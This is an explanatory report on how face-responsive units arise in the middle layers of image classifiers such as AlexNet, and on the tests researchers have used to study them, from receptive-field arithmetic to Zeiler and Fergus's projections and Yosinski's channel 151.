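# How face detectors emerge in the middle layers of image classifiers, and how they are tested

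## What a unit in the middle of an image classifier computes

In research on image classifiers, a face detector is a unit inside a neural network that responds strongly to faces although nobody trained the network to find them. Such units appear in convolutional neural networks, which became the dominant programs in computer vision in the 2010s. They are partway through the network, after the stages that respond to edges and colours and before the stage that outputs the name of a class. The best-known case is channel 151 of the fifth convolutional layer in a network that Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) inspected live in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*. It responds to the faces of people, lions and cats. Researchers disagree about whether "detector" is the right word. Much of that disagreement is about what a single unit computes and how much of the image can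 affect it, both of which can be stated fairly exactly.

The running example here is AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto in 2012. It won that year's ImageNet challenge, a contest in classifying photographs. The right class was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, and the runner-up's error rate was more than ten percentage points higher. Although AlexNet is long obsolete as a classifier, it is a useful example because the network of Yosinski and colleagues is a near copy of it, many later studies of face units use it, and it is small enough to work through by hand.

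### Filters, channels and grids

AlexNet takes in a photograph as a grid of 227 by 227 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. (The 2012 paper gives 224, but that doesn't match the network's other dimensions, and later implementations use 227.) The first convolutional layer, conv1, has 96 filters, each a block of 11 by 11 by 3 weights, or 363 in total. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. The sum is large when the patch of the picture resembles the pattern of the weights. The network then moves the filter four pixels and repeats the calculation. The filter fits in (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 positions in each direction, so it produces a 55 by 55 grid of numbers.

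A channel is one filter applied at every position of a layer, and its outputs form a grid. A unit is one cell of that grid, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given image. Papers don't always follow this distinction. For example, *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) uses "unit" for a whole channel.

All the units in a channel share the same weights, so they compute the same function at different places in the picture. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) counted more than 1.5 million units in AlexNet, treating every sub-step of every layer separately, but only 22,096 that differ in more than position. In the convolutional layers, they therefore tested only the central unit of each channel.

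After the weighted sum comes the rectifier, which replaces every negative number with zero. Written out, the activation of a unit is

activation = max(0, b + Σ w·x)

where the x are the inputs under the filter, the w its weights and b the bias. The rectifier looks trivial, but a weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum. A stack of convolutions with nothing in between would collapse into a single filter, and depth would buy nothing.

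Max pooling, which has no weights, follows conv1, conv2 and conv5. It slides a window of 3 by 3 cells over each channel's grid, two cells at a time, and keeps only the largest activation in each window. This shrinks the grid (from 55 by 55 to 27 by 27 after conv1), and shifting a pattern by one cell often leaves the pooled number unchanged. AlexNet also rescales activations after the first two layers by dividing each one by a measure of the activity in neighbouring channels at the same position, but the rest of this report does not depend on that step.

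From conv2 onwards, each layer repeats the operation on the channels of the layer below instead of the three colours. A conv5 filter covers 3 by 3 cells in 192 of conv4's 384 channels, so it has 1,728 weights. It covers only half the channels because the network was too big for one graphics card of 2012, and its makers split it over two. Conv5 has 256 channels, each a 13 by 13 grid, for a total of 43,264 units. Each grid keeps the layout of the photograph, so a high number in its upper left corner comes from something in the upper left of the photograph. Yosinski and colleagues could therefore show the whole layer on a screen as 256 small grey images.

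The last three layers are fully connected. The pooled output of conv5 is a 6-by-6 grid in 256 channels, or 9,216 numbers, and each of the 4,096 units in the first fully connected layer has a separate weight for each number. The second also has 4,096 units. The third has 1,000, one for each class, and the network turns their outputs into probabilities that add up to one. The units in these layers are not arranged in a grid, and their order is arbitrary. The three layers hold about 96% of the network's 60.9 million weights, so the convolutional layers, where the face units are, hold only about 4%.

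Conv5 is the fifth of the network's eight layers with weights, and Pospisil and colleagues count conv3 to conv5 as the middle layers. One could as fairly call it late, because it is the last convolutional layer. Both descriptions matter for face units. Three more layers of computation follow conv5 before the network outputs a class, but conv5 is deep enough for its units to respond to complicated patterns. Their activations also still show where in the picture those patterns are.

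### How much of the picture reaches a unit

The receptive field of a unit is the part of the input image that can affect it. For a conv1 unit this is simply the 11 by 11 pixels under its filter. For later units one works upwards through the layers and keeps track of two numbers: the width of the receptive field and the spacing, which is the distance in image pixels between the receptive fields of neighbouring units. A window k cells wide takes in the receptive field of its first cell and then k − 1 further steps, so

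new width = old width + (k − 1) × old spacing.

Whenever a layer moves its window more than one cell at a time, the spacing multiplies by that step, the stride.

A conv1 unit takes input from a patch of the image 11 pixels wide, and the patches of neighboring units are spaced 4 pixels apart. The first pooling layer combines three cells across, which widens the patch to 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels, and its stride of two doubles the spacing to 8. Conv2 combines five cells across, which widens the patch to 19 + 4 × 8 = 51 pixels. The second pooling layer widens it to 51 + 2 × 8 = 67 pixels and doubles the spacing to 16. Conv3, conv4 and conv5 each combine three cells across at that spacing, so each adds 2 × 16 = 32 pixels, giving widths of 99, 131 and 163 pixels.

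| Stage | Window | Grid | Channels | Spacing (pixels) | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11 × 11 | 55 × 55 | 96 | 4 | 11 |
| pooling | 3 × 3 | 27 × 27 | 96 | 8 | 19 |
| conv2 | 5 × 5 | 27 × 27 | 256 | 8 | 51 |
| pooling | 3 × 3 | 13 × 13 | 256 | 16 | 67 |
| conv3 | 3 × 3 | 13 × 13 | 384 | 16 | 99 |
| conv4 | 3 × 3 | 13 × 13 | 384 | 16 | 131 |
| conv5 | 3 × 3 | 13 × 13 | 256 | 16 | 163 |
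| pooling | 3 × 3 | 6 × 6 | 256 | 32 | 195 |

Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, reduce the step-by-step rule to one formula. The width of a receptive field is 1 plus the sum, over all layers, of (k − 1) times the product of the strides of the earlier layers. For AlexNet after its last pooling, they get a width of 195 pixels and a spacing of 32, as in the table. Units at the edge of a grid have receptive fields that extend past the edge of the image, where the network fills in zeros. The central conv5 unit's receptive field lies entirely within the image and covers 163 by 163 pixels, about half the image's area, while that of a unit in the corner of the grid covers only 99 by 99 pixels of the image.

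In an ordinary head-and-shoulders photograph, a face might be 100 pixels high. A conv1 unit's 11-pixel patch might cover the corner of an eye, or a stretch of jawline that looks like the rim of a plate. If the jawline and plate patches are identical, no choice of weights will make the unit respond to only one of them. A conv2 unit's 51-pixel patch can cover an eye and its eyebrow. A conv3 unit's patch can cover nearly the whole face, and a conv5 unit's can cover the whole head with some neck and shoulder.

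A face detector needs depth as well as a large enough receptive field. A face in the background of a crowd scene may be only 10 pixels high and fit inside conv1's 11-pixel receptive field, but a conv1 unit computes only one weighted sum. This amounts to comparing the patch with a fixed template, and a template that matches a pale face against a dark wall fails on a dark face against a pale wall. By conv5, the signal has gone through five rounds of weighted sums and rectifiers. A conv5 filter could, for example, add up evidence in its upper cells from several conv4 channels that respond to eyes under different lighting, and in its lower cells from others that respond to mouths. The architecture makes this possible but doesn't guarantee that any filter will do it.

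The 163 pixels are also an upper limit, and the part of the image that matters in practice is much smaller. To measure it, Zhou and colleagues took the images that activated a channel most, covered a patch of 11 by 11 pixels at one place after another (about 5,000 altered copies of each image), and recorded how much the activation changed each time. Then they centred the resulting maps on the most active unit and averaged them. In the network with AlexNet's architecture that they tested on ImageNet's classes, the measured width after the first pooling was 17.9 pixels, close to the theoretical 19. In higher layers the measured width fell much further below the theoretical one, with 60 pixels against 131 at conv4, and 70 against 195 after the last pooling, with a spread of about 22 pixels between channels.

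Pixels near the centre of a unit's receptive field influence it more, partly because they can reach it by more routes. Two stacked filters, each three cells wide, span five pixels. The middle pixel can reach the output by three routes, its neighbours by two and the outermost pixels by one. The imbalance grows with more layers. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that influence falls off from the centre along a bell curve and that the effective field occupies only a fraction of the theoretical one.

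Seventy pixels is enough to cover a face of moderate size, so conv5 units could still respond to whole faces. When a face fills the frame, though, a conv5 unit may be responding mostly to one part of it, such as the eyes and nose, and its activation alone doesn't show which part.

### When the face moves

Suppose a face moves 32 pixels to the right in the photograph. Neighbouring conv5 units are 16 pixels apart, so each unit now receives what the unit two cells to its left received before. The weights are the same in both places, so if the channel responds to faces, its peak response also moves two cells to the right in the 13-by-13 grid. This matching shift in the response is called equivariance to position.

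Invariance to position is a different property, meaning that the response stays the same when the object moves. Taking the largest number in the 13-by-13 grid would give an invariant measure of whether a face is present anywhere, because the maximum does not depend on which cell it came from. This measure would no longer contain the face's location.

The equivariance is exact only under three conditions, so in ordinary use it is approximate. First, the shift must be a multiple of 16 pixels. A face that moves by 8 pixels lands between two cells, which can change the peak's height as well as its position. Second, the face must stay far enough from the image edges that zero padding doesn't affect the response. Third, the background must move with the face. When a person walks across a room, the face appears against a different background within the receptive field.

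Convolution makes a filter equivariant whatever its weights, so even a random filter's response moves with the pattern that drives it. When a face channel tracks a face around the image, the tracking is therefore only weak evidence of learning, and the interesting fact is that the channel responds to faces at all. Convolution does not make the response invariant, meaning unchanged when the pattern moves. Nor does the rest of AlexNet's architecture guarantee this, because the network never takes the maximum over a whole grid, and its first fully connected layer has separate weights for each of the 36 positions that remain after the last pooling. Pospisil and colleagues found that units in the last layers were tolerant of position after training but very rarely so in a copy of the network with its random starting weights, so the architecture alone does not explain the tolerance.

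### A thousand classes and no face

Training sets all of these weights. They start as small random numbers. For each photograph the network outputs 1,000 probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct class: zero if that probability was one, and larger the smaller it was. An algorithm known as backpropagation then works out, for every weight in every layer, how the loss would change if the weight rose slightly, and gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

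w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. AlexNet went through 1.2 million photographs about 90 times, in five or six days on two graphics cards. The loss depends on the class and on nothing else. There is no target for conv5, and a channel there ends up with whatever weights made the final answer better, given what all the other channels were doing at the time.

The photographs came from ImageNet, which researchers introduced in 2009 with over 3 million labelled images in more than 5,000 categories. Typical datasets at the time had tens of thousands of images. ImageNet's categories follow WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. The contest built on ImageNet ran every year from 2010 and drew more than fifty institutions, according to its organisers in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014).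 AlexNet's version of the task uses 1,000 of the categories, with over a million images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024).

The thousand classes are an odd selection, and the reasons for it are not entirely clear. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, counts 118 dog breeds and three kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver) among them. None of the classes is "face", "head" or "person".

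People also appear in ImageNet images whose labels name other things, such as chairs, dogs or beer bottles. Yang, Yau and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, found at least one face in 17% of the images. The network therefore processed many faces during training, but training never directly corrected it for missing one. Any pressure towards a face channel had to come indirectly, through mistakes on classes such as groom, barber chair and beer bottle. The three person classes do not change this much, since a face is of little help in telling a groom from a baseball player.

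That is why a face unit came as a surprise. It would have been equally reasonable to expect the middle channels to specialise in parts of the thousand classes, such as wheels or dogs' ears, or to expect information about human faces to be spread thinly over many channels, none of which would make sense on its own. Units for animal faces are less surprising, because detecting heads and muzzles directly helps a network separate 118 breeds of dog.

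## 2012 to 2014: the first face units and the first tools for seeing them

Neuroscientists found face-responsive cells in monkey brains long before anyone found such units in an image classifier. Desimone, Albright and colleagues (1984), in *Stimulus-Selective Properties of Inferior Temporal Neurons in the Macaque*, recorded from single cells in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. Their laboratory had reported a cell that responded to the shape of a monkey's hand in 1969, and in 1972 a few cells that responded more to photographs of faces than to anything else the researchers tried. The 1984 survey was the first systematic one. Such cells were rare in most of the area, where three of 151 cells responded best to faces and two to hands. In a small zone inside a nearby groove of the cortex, 17 of 50 cells responded strongly to a model of a face and weakly or not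 at all to other objects, such as an apple or a toy snake.

Desimone and colleagues then altered the faces to find out which features affected the responses of these 20 face cells. All 20 responded to human and monkey faces, and the face's size and exact position didn't matter much. Removing the eyes or the snout weakened the response, and rearranging the parts of the face almost eliminated it, so the cells were not simply responding to an edge or a patch of colour. Even so, the researchers concluded that most cells in the area are not "detectors" of complex objects.

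The extreme version of the idea is the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one complex and meaningful thing, such as the sight of one's grandmother. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "grandmother cell"*, traces the term to a parable that Jerry Lettvin told in 1967. The rival view is that the brain represents such things by a pattern of activity across many neurons.

Kunihiko Fukushima, at the Japanese broadcaster NHK's laboratories, had both the monkey cells and the grandmother cell in mind when he designed an ancestor of today's convolutional networks. The network, described in *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980), alternates layers of two kinds of cell. S-cells match a small pattern, and all the S-cells in one "cell-plane" have the same weights at different positions, like the units of a channel. A C-cell responds whenever at least one S-cell in its neighbourhood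 responds strongly, so it tolerates small shifts, much as max pooling does. The network had three such pairs of layers, and each C-cell in the last layer covered the whole 16 by 16 input. After Fukushima showed it the digits 0 to 4 twenty times each, without labels, each digit activated exactly one C-cell in the last layer, wherever the digit appeared. With ten digits, the result was sensitive to the settings.

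The neocognitron gave some reason to expect that stacking layers of matching and pooling would produce units for whole objects. But its object cells responded to the same patterns it was trained on, and they were in the last layer rather than the middle.

### A face unit from unlabelled video

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, asked whether a face unit could form without labels. They presented the work in 2012, the year of AlexNet. An earlier network had learned to detect faces from a collection of aligned face photographs, but assembling such a collection already involves much of the labelling. Le and colleagues instead took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and shrank it to 200 by 200 pixels. To estimate how common faces were, they ran an off-the-shelf face detector on 100,000 random patches of 60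 by 60 pixels, and it marked fewer than 3% of them as faces.

Their network was an autoencoder, meaning that it learns to reconstruct its input from its own activations. It has three identical stages. In each, a layer of filters looks at patches of 18 by 18 cells, a pooling layer combines 5 by 5 neighbouring outputs of one filter map by taking the square root of their summed squares, and a third layer rescales the result relative to its surroundings. For an input x, each stage tries to minimize

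‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx)²)

where W₁ holds the filters, W₂ the weights that rebuild the input from their outputs, and Hⱼ the fixed weights of pooling unit j. The first term grows when the filters lose information about the input. The second grows with the total activity of the pooling units, so training favours representations in which few of them are active at once (λ, set to 0.1, balances the two, and ε is a small constant). Le and colleagues trained all three stages together for three days on 1,000 machines. The network had a billion weights, while the other large networks of the time had around 10 million.

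Units at different positions in this network did not share weights, so it was not strictly convolutional. It was not a classifier either, although the researchers later used its features as the starting point for one. Both differences affect how the result bears on AlexNet. Without shared weights, each unit had to become tolerant of changes in position through pooling and training. But faces recur in video frames, so a compact representation of faces directly helps a network reconstruct those frames. AlexNet's training does not reward such a representation in this way.

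To look for a face unit, Le and colleagues assembled 37,000 test images, made up of 13,026 faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild and 23,974 random images from ImageNet. They recorded the activation of each neuron (their word for a single unit) on every image, tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activation, and kept the threshold that best separated faces from the other images. The best neuron classified 81.7% of the images correctly. They ran the same kind of test for human bodies and cat faces, with the same proportion of positive images.

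| Percentage of images classified correctly | Faces | Human bodies | Cat faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Best neuron before training | 67.0 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| Best neuron in the first layer | 71.0 | 67.2 | 67.1 |
| Best of 100,000 image templates | 74.0 | 68.1 | 67.8 |
| Best ordinary deep autoencoder | 72.3 | 71.2 | 68.3 |
| Best neuron after training | 81.7 | 76.7 | 74.8 |

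The templates are a useful baseline because they involve no learned features. Each is a picture from the training set, and its score for a test image is how closely the two match. One well-chosen picture gets 74.0% of the face test right, which gives more than half of the neuron's gain in accuracy over always answering "no".

Choosing both the neuron and its threshold on the test images inflates the result a little. But the same selection raised the untrained network's score only from 64.8% to 67.0%, so it cannot account for much of the 81.7%. The image sources are a bigger concern, because the faces came from one collection and most of the other images from another. A neuron could score well partly by responding to differences in framing or style between the two collections.

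An accuracy of 81.7% is also not very reliable for something called a detector. The neuron made about 6,800 mistakes on 37,000 images, roughly half as many as labeling every image "no face" would produce. Faces made up 35% of the test, far more than in the video frames. If the neuron had the same error rate on faces and non-faces, and only 3% of images contained a face, about seven of every eight images it marked as faces would contain none. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the neuron would then miss more faces.

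Le and colleagues took two kinds of picture as confirmation that the neuron's preferred stimulus is a face. The first was the set of 48 test images that activated the neuron most strongly. They produced the second by activation maximization, starting from an arbitrary image and changing its pixels step by step to raise the neuron's output while holding the input's overall magnitude fixed.

They also shifted and rescaled ten photographs of faces, and used ten sequences of heads turning from side to side. In each case they plotted the neuron's average response against the amount of change, and they judged the neuron robust to all three changes. The result for turning heads is the most interesting, because nothing in the architecture is designed to handle them. But ten faces is a small sample, and an average response does not show how many of the altered faces would still have passed the threshold.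 The researchers also did not rearrange the parts of the faces, a test that had been very informative in monkeys.

In the most important control, Le and colleagues ran the face detector over the training set, removed every frame in which it found a face, and retrained the network. The best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%, slightly below the best template. Seeing faces during training therefore accounted for most of the gain in this network. Some of the remaining 7.7 points above always answering "no" may come from faces the detector missed or from things that resemble faces. From 2021 onwards, researchers returned to the question with classifiers and found a less simple answer.

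The neurons for cat faces and human bodies show that human faces are not a special case, at least when the training data comes from YouTube videos. Both neurons scored lower than the human-face neuron but beat all the baselines. Each test compared one category with distractors, so we cannot tell from the accuracies whether the best human-face neuron also responded to cats. This matters for channel 151, which responds to a mixture of human and animal faces.

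### Projecting a response back to pixels

AlexNet's success in late 2012 made understanding classifiers more pressing. Its first-layer filters are easy to inspect because their weights apply to pixels, so they can be displayed as small coloured patches. A conv5 filter's weights apply to conv4's channels, so a picture of them would be uninterpretable. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) got around this by tracing a single activation back to the image.

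Zeiler and Fergus trained a network similar to AlexNet on the same thousand classes, with smaller filters and a smaller stride in the first layer. To examine a channel, which they called a "feature map", they ran a photograph through the network and picked one activation, for instance the highest in the channel's grid. They set every other activation in that layer to zero, then worked back down through the layers, undoing each operation as far as possible.

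The filtering step is reversed by multiplying the filter's weights by the activation and copying the result into the layer below, at the positions the filter had covered. Overlapping copies add up. The rectifier then sets negative values to zero, because activations in the original network are never negative.

Pooling is harder to undo, because it discards all but the largest value in each window. Zeiler and Fergus therefore record the position of each maximum as the image passes up through the network, in what they call switches. On the way back down to the pixels, they put each value in its recorded position and fill the rest of the window with zeros. The result is a picture that resembles a small piece of the photograph, in which the parts that contributed most to the activation stand out.

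Each projection depends on the photograph as well as the channel. The switches place strokes where they were in that image, so some of a projection's resemblance to a face comes from the face in the photograph. For this reason, Zeiler and Fergus showed nine projections per channel, from the nine validation images that activated it most, next to the matching patches of the photographs. In one layer-5 example, the nine patches seem to have nothing in common, but the projections show the grass behind the objects, which someone looking only at the top-activating images could easily have missed.

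In the projections, layer 2 responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours, and layer 3 to textures such as meshes and to printed text. Layer 4 was more class-specific, with channels for dogs' faces and birds' legs. Layer 5 showed whole objects in varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs. This progression fits what each layer's receptive field and depth allow, but the descriptions are the researchers' reading of a random sample of channels. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a review, calls this subjectivity a major limitation of visualization in general.

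Zeiler and Fergus used five frontal pictures of dogs to test whether layer 5, the last convolutional layer, represents the parts of a face consistently. They covered the same part in each picture, for example the left eye. If layer 5 represents left eyes consistently, covering them should push the same activations up or down in all five dogs. They counted how often the directions of change disagreed between dogs, so a lower score means more consistency. In layer 5 the scores were 0.069 for the left eye, 0.067 for the right eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for randomly placed patches. By layer 7, the second fully connected layer, the difference had almost disappeared. Five dogs are a small sample, but the result suggests that layer 5 represents the parts of a face consistently and that later layers do so less.

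Zeiler and Fergus also followed a random set of channels through training, which lasted 70 passes through the data. The lower layers settled within a few passes, while the upper ones developed only after 40 to 50. Their display showed the strongest activation in the whole training set at each stage, so it could change abruptly when a different image produced the strongest activation. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, found that conv5 as a whole becomes useful much sooner. They used AlexNet's conv5 activations at different points in training to classify photographs from PASCAL, a smaller dataset with 20 object classes. After about three passes, the score was already 81% of its final value. A conv5 channel may therefore respond to something useful early and keep changing for most of the training.

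To test tolerance of movement, they shifted, rescaled and rotated five photographs and measured how far the activations of a whole layer moved from their original values. Small changes had a dramatic effect on the first layer and a much milder one on layer 7. The probability of the correct class stayed largely stable under shifts and rescaling, but not under rotation, except for objects that look similar when turned, such as an entertainment centre. These measurements describe the bottom and top of the network, and each one sums over thousands of units, so they don't show how any single conv5 channel responds to a face that moves or tilts.

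### The faces and the dog

In the most informative experiment for face units, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph. At each position, they recorded the probability of the correct class and the total activity of the layer-5 channel that had responded most strongly to the intact picture. If the classifier relies mainly on that channel, both should fall at the same positions.

In a photograph of a Pomeranian, the strongest channel responded to the dog's face, and covering the face lowered both the channel's activity and the probability of "Pomeranian". With the face covered and a ball still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest channel responded to lettering on the car, but the classification depended most on a wheel.

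The third photograph contained several objects, including a dog and some faces. The most active channel in layer 5 responded to the faces, but the classification depended on the dog, since the probability of the correct class fell when the square covered the dog. This face channel, in a network trained on ImageNet's classes, predates Yosinski and colleagues' description of channel 151 by two years.

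Zeiler and Fergus attribute the mismatch to the classifier using many channels at once. That is surely right, since the fully connected layers can weight the same strong activation lightly for one class and heavily for another. A face channel may not help the classifier recognize dogs but still help it recognize other classes. One photograph isn't enough to tell whether it does, and covering part of the photograph affects every channel that responds to that part. To measure what a single channel contributes, researchers have to switch it off without changing the picture, which they began to do systematically a few years later.

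### Any direction, or one unit?

A month after Zeiler and Fergus posted their paper, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, questioned whether single units deserve attention. For an image x, the activations of a layer with n units form a point φ(x) in n-dimensional space, with one axis per unit. A unit's top-activating images are those with the largest ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, where eᵢ is the direction of axis i. But one can just as well pick a random direction v, which mixes all the units in random proportions, and look for the images with the largest ⟨φ(x), v⟩.

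Szegedy and colleagues compared single units with random directions in a network trained on handwritten digits and in AlexNet. The top images for random directions seemed to have as much in common as those for single units. In the digit network, for instance, one random direction favoured digits with a loop at the lower left. The researchers concluded that the meaning lies in a layer's space as a whole, and that its units are no better as axes than a random set of directions. If so, a face unit may be only one of countless directions that would look equally meaningful.

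Their evidence did not fully support their conclusion. They judged the rows of images by eye, without counting how many directions made sense or asking anyone else to rate them. The test is also easy to pass, because a layer useful for classification gives similar activations to similar images, so the images at the far end of almost any direction tend to look alike.

The architecture also gives a reason to expect individual units to be special. The rectifier acts on each unit separately, so rotating the axes before applying it would change what the network computes. Szegedy and colleagues compared their result with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words, but word vectors work equally well after any rotation.

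Testing whether single units are more meaningful than other directions in a layer required a count. In 2017, researchers rotated a layer's axes and found that far fewer of the new directions matched a recognisable concept. The claim that units are no more meaningful than other directions has therefore lasted less well than the more general idea that features are directions in the space of activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) treats features this way, and these directions may or may not line up with a single unit.

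### The search for grandmother cells

Agrawal and colleagues objected to top-activating images for a different reason. If the ten images that activate a channel most strongly all show cats, we still don't know how it responds to other cats, or how often it responds to anything else. They therefore required a grandmother-cell filter for cats to respond strongly to all cats and to nothing else.

They measured this with average precision. They cut out each object in the PASCAL photographs along its labelled box, then ranked the objects by how strongly a given conv5 channel responded, using the largest activation in the channel's 6 by 6 grid after pooling. For cats, precision at any point in the ranking is the share of objects so far that are cats, and recall is the share of all cats found so far. Average precision combines the two over the whole ranking, and a perfect grandmother-cell filter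 would score 100%.

By this standard, conv5 had something like grandmother cells for only a few of the 20 classes, such as bicycle, person, car and cat. For most classes, even the best channels lost precision quickly as recall rose.

Next they counted how many channels it takes to recognise a class. They trained a linear classifier on all 256 channels, ranked the channels by the size of their weights, and trained new classifiers on only the highest-ranked ones. Most classes needed around 30 to 40 channels to reach 90% of the full performance, but the person class needed 15, cats 20, and cows and sofas 100 each. Reaching half the full performance took one channel for persons, two for cats and 25 for sofas.

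The single channel for persons is only weak evidence of a face detector. Persons are by far the most common objects in PASCAL, so even a channel that responded at random would have a fairly high average precision for them, and half the full performance is not hard to reach. PASCAL also labels whole persons, not faces. A channel that responded only to faces would lose precision on people seen from behind, even if it detected every face. A channel for shirts or shoulders could also do well on persons without responding to faces at all. To tell these channels apart, someone had to label the parts of the images that they respond to.

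Agrawal and colleagues also tested whether it matters where a channel responds. When they replaced each channel's conv5 grid with its largest value, the score of a linear classifier trained on the activations fell only slightly, from 65.6% to 62.5% on PASCAL, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 43.2% to 41.5%. The score for locating objects fell much more, from 47.6% to 25.4%. When a conv5 channel's response moves with a face, its position therefore helps to locate the face, but a classifier mostly doesn't need it.

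## 2014 to 2015: detectors for things nobody labelled

Late in 2014, Zhou and colleagues asked people to name what the channels in the middle of a network respond to. They were mainly interested in a network that classifies scenes, such as bedrooms, bookstores and art galleries. It is unclear what the inner channels of an object classifier should represent, because the useful parts of an object need not be the parts that have names. For instance, the parts of a face that matter for recognition may not be the eyes, nose and mouth. Scenes are easier to reason about because they consist largely of objects. If a network trained only on scene labels formed channels for beds and lamps, those channels could not have come from object labels.

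The researchers compared two networks with AlexNet's architecture. One was trained on 1.3 million photographs to recognise ImageNet's thousand classes, and its top prediction was correct for 57.4% of test images. The other was trained on 2.4 million photographs from a collection called Places to recognise 205 kinds of scene, and its top prediction was correct 50.0% of the time.

### Sixty cut-outs per channel

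Zhou and colleagues first tested whether the scene network relies on objects. They removed outlined objects and surfaces one at a time from photographs it classified correctly, always choosing the one whose removal lowered the correct class's score least, until the network got the scene wrong. The bed remained at the end in 87% of bedrooms, compared with 28% for walls and 21% for windows. The bookcase remained in 96% of bookstores. This shows that the network's answer depends on objects, but the information about beds could still be spread over hundreds of channels.

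To study individual channels, they ran 200,000 images through both networks and, for each channel, ranked the images by how strongly the channel responded. They then used the channel's effective receptive field, known from their sliding-patch test, to crop each image to the region the channel was responding to. Without this cropping, someone looking at sixty photographs of kitchens would have to guess whether the channel responded to the oven, the tiles or the lamp.

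Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then looked at the 60 strongest cut-outs for each channel. They described the common theme in their own words, marked the cut-outs that didn't fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six groups, from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. To catch careless workers, each set included three images with strongly negative scores, and workers could not submit until they had marked these as not fitting.

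A channel's precision is the percentage of cut-outs that fit the theme. Zhou and colleagues analysed only channels with a precision above 75%, meaning at least 46 of the 60 cut-outs, and about 60% of the channels in each layer passed. *Understand and Leverage the Internal Representations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, a later set of slides by Zhou, gives examples of channels after the last pooling step. One that workers labelled "legs" had a precision of 96%, one for lamps had 84%, and one for pool tables had 70%, which is below the cutoff.

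In both networks, the early layers had more channels for colours and simple elements, and the later layers had more for objects and scenes. After the last pooling, 141 of the scene network's 256 channels detected objects. Zhou's slides list 151 object detectors for the scene network and 59 for the ImageNet network. By either count, more than half of the scene network's channels at this stage detected objects, although its training labels named no objects.

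The ImageNet network had more channels for object parts, especially around conv4. Heads are object parts in the scheme the workers used, so a count of whole-object channels can miss a face channel.

These precision figures are based on 60 cut-outs from 200,000 images, the top 0.03%, so Agrawal and colleagues' objection to top-activating images applies to them too. Zhou and colleagues also tested the scene network's channels on 8,220 photographs in which people had outlined every object. Many channels located their object very well. Zhou and colleagues did not run this check on the ImageNet network's face channels. Their method also needed a person to examine every channel, which Zhou later listed as its main drawback.

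### A network in front of a camera

In December 2014, Yosinski and Lipson presented *Playing with Convnets*, a conference demonstration that connected a video camera to a trained network so that visitors could watch their own effect on its activations. Yosinski and colleagues developed the idea into free software the following year. Its main window shows how every channel of a layer changes with the camera picture. The user can select a channel to enlarge its 13-by-13 grid and see its activity projected back to pixels with Zeiler and Fergus's method.

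Beside the live picture, the software shows images from stored files: the nine training-image patches that activated the channel most, the projections of those nine patches, and nine synthetic images. Searching the 1.3 million training images for every channel's top nine took 40 hours, according to the software's manual, *Deep Visualization Toolbox* (Yosinski, 2015).

The network had the ordinary weaknesses of its time. According to Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, the correct class was missing from its five best guesses for 20.1% of images, compared with 18.2% for AlexNet. (AlexNet's 15.3% in the contest came from averaging several networks.)

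Yosinski and colleagues were surprised to find single channels in conv4 and conv5 that responded to faces, text, flowers and fruit. Conv5 also had channels for shoulders. The thousand training classes include flowers and fruit, but not faces, shoulders or text. Szegedy and colleagues had recently argued that meaning lies in a layer as a whole, and these channels seemed to be an exception.

They also noticed that activations in conv5, in the middle of the network, were much more stable than the output. When a person sat in front of the camera with no ImageNet object in view, no class had a high probability, but the probabilities kept changing, often because of camera noise alone. The first two fully connected layers were similarly unstable. A conv5 channel could therefore keep responding to a face while the network's top prediction switched between wrong classes.

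### What they did with channel 151

Yosinski and colleagues tested channel 151 of conv5 by watching its grid of activations while they changed the size, pose, lighting and surroundings of a face on camera. They judged the response robust to all four changes. The channel also responded to lions' faces in a photograph and to a cat's face.

The bright spot's movement with a face is the least informative of these observations, because any filter's response moves with the pattern that triggers it. Researchers measured invariance to position properly only from 2018 onwards. The observations about size, pose and lighting are more informative, because nothing in the architecture makes a filter respond alike to a large face and a small one, or to a face lit from the left and one lit from the right. Any such tolerance must therefore come from training.

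Yosinski and colleagues judged all of this by eye. They set no threshold for what counts as a response and give no accuracy for any channel, so we don't know how many faces channel 151 misses. They also don't describe testing it on objects that resemble faces, such as a clock or a plate with two olives on it, which would have given some idea of its false alarms. Le and colleagues, by contrast, measured their neuron's accuracy on a fixed set of images.

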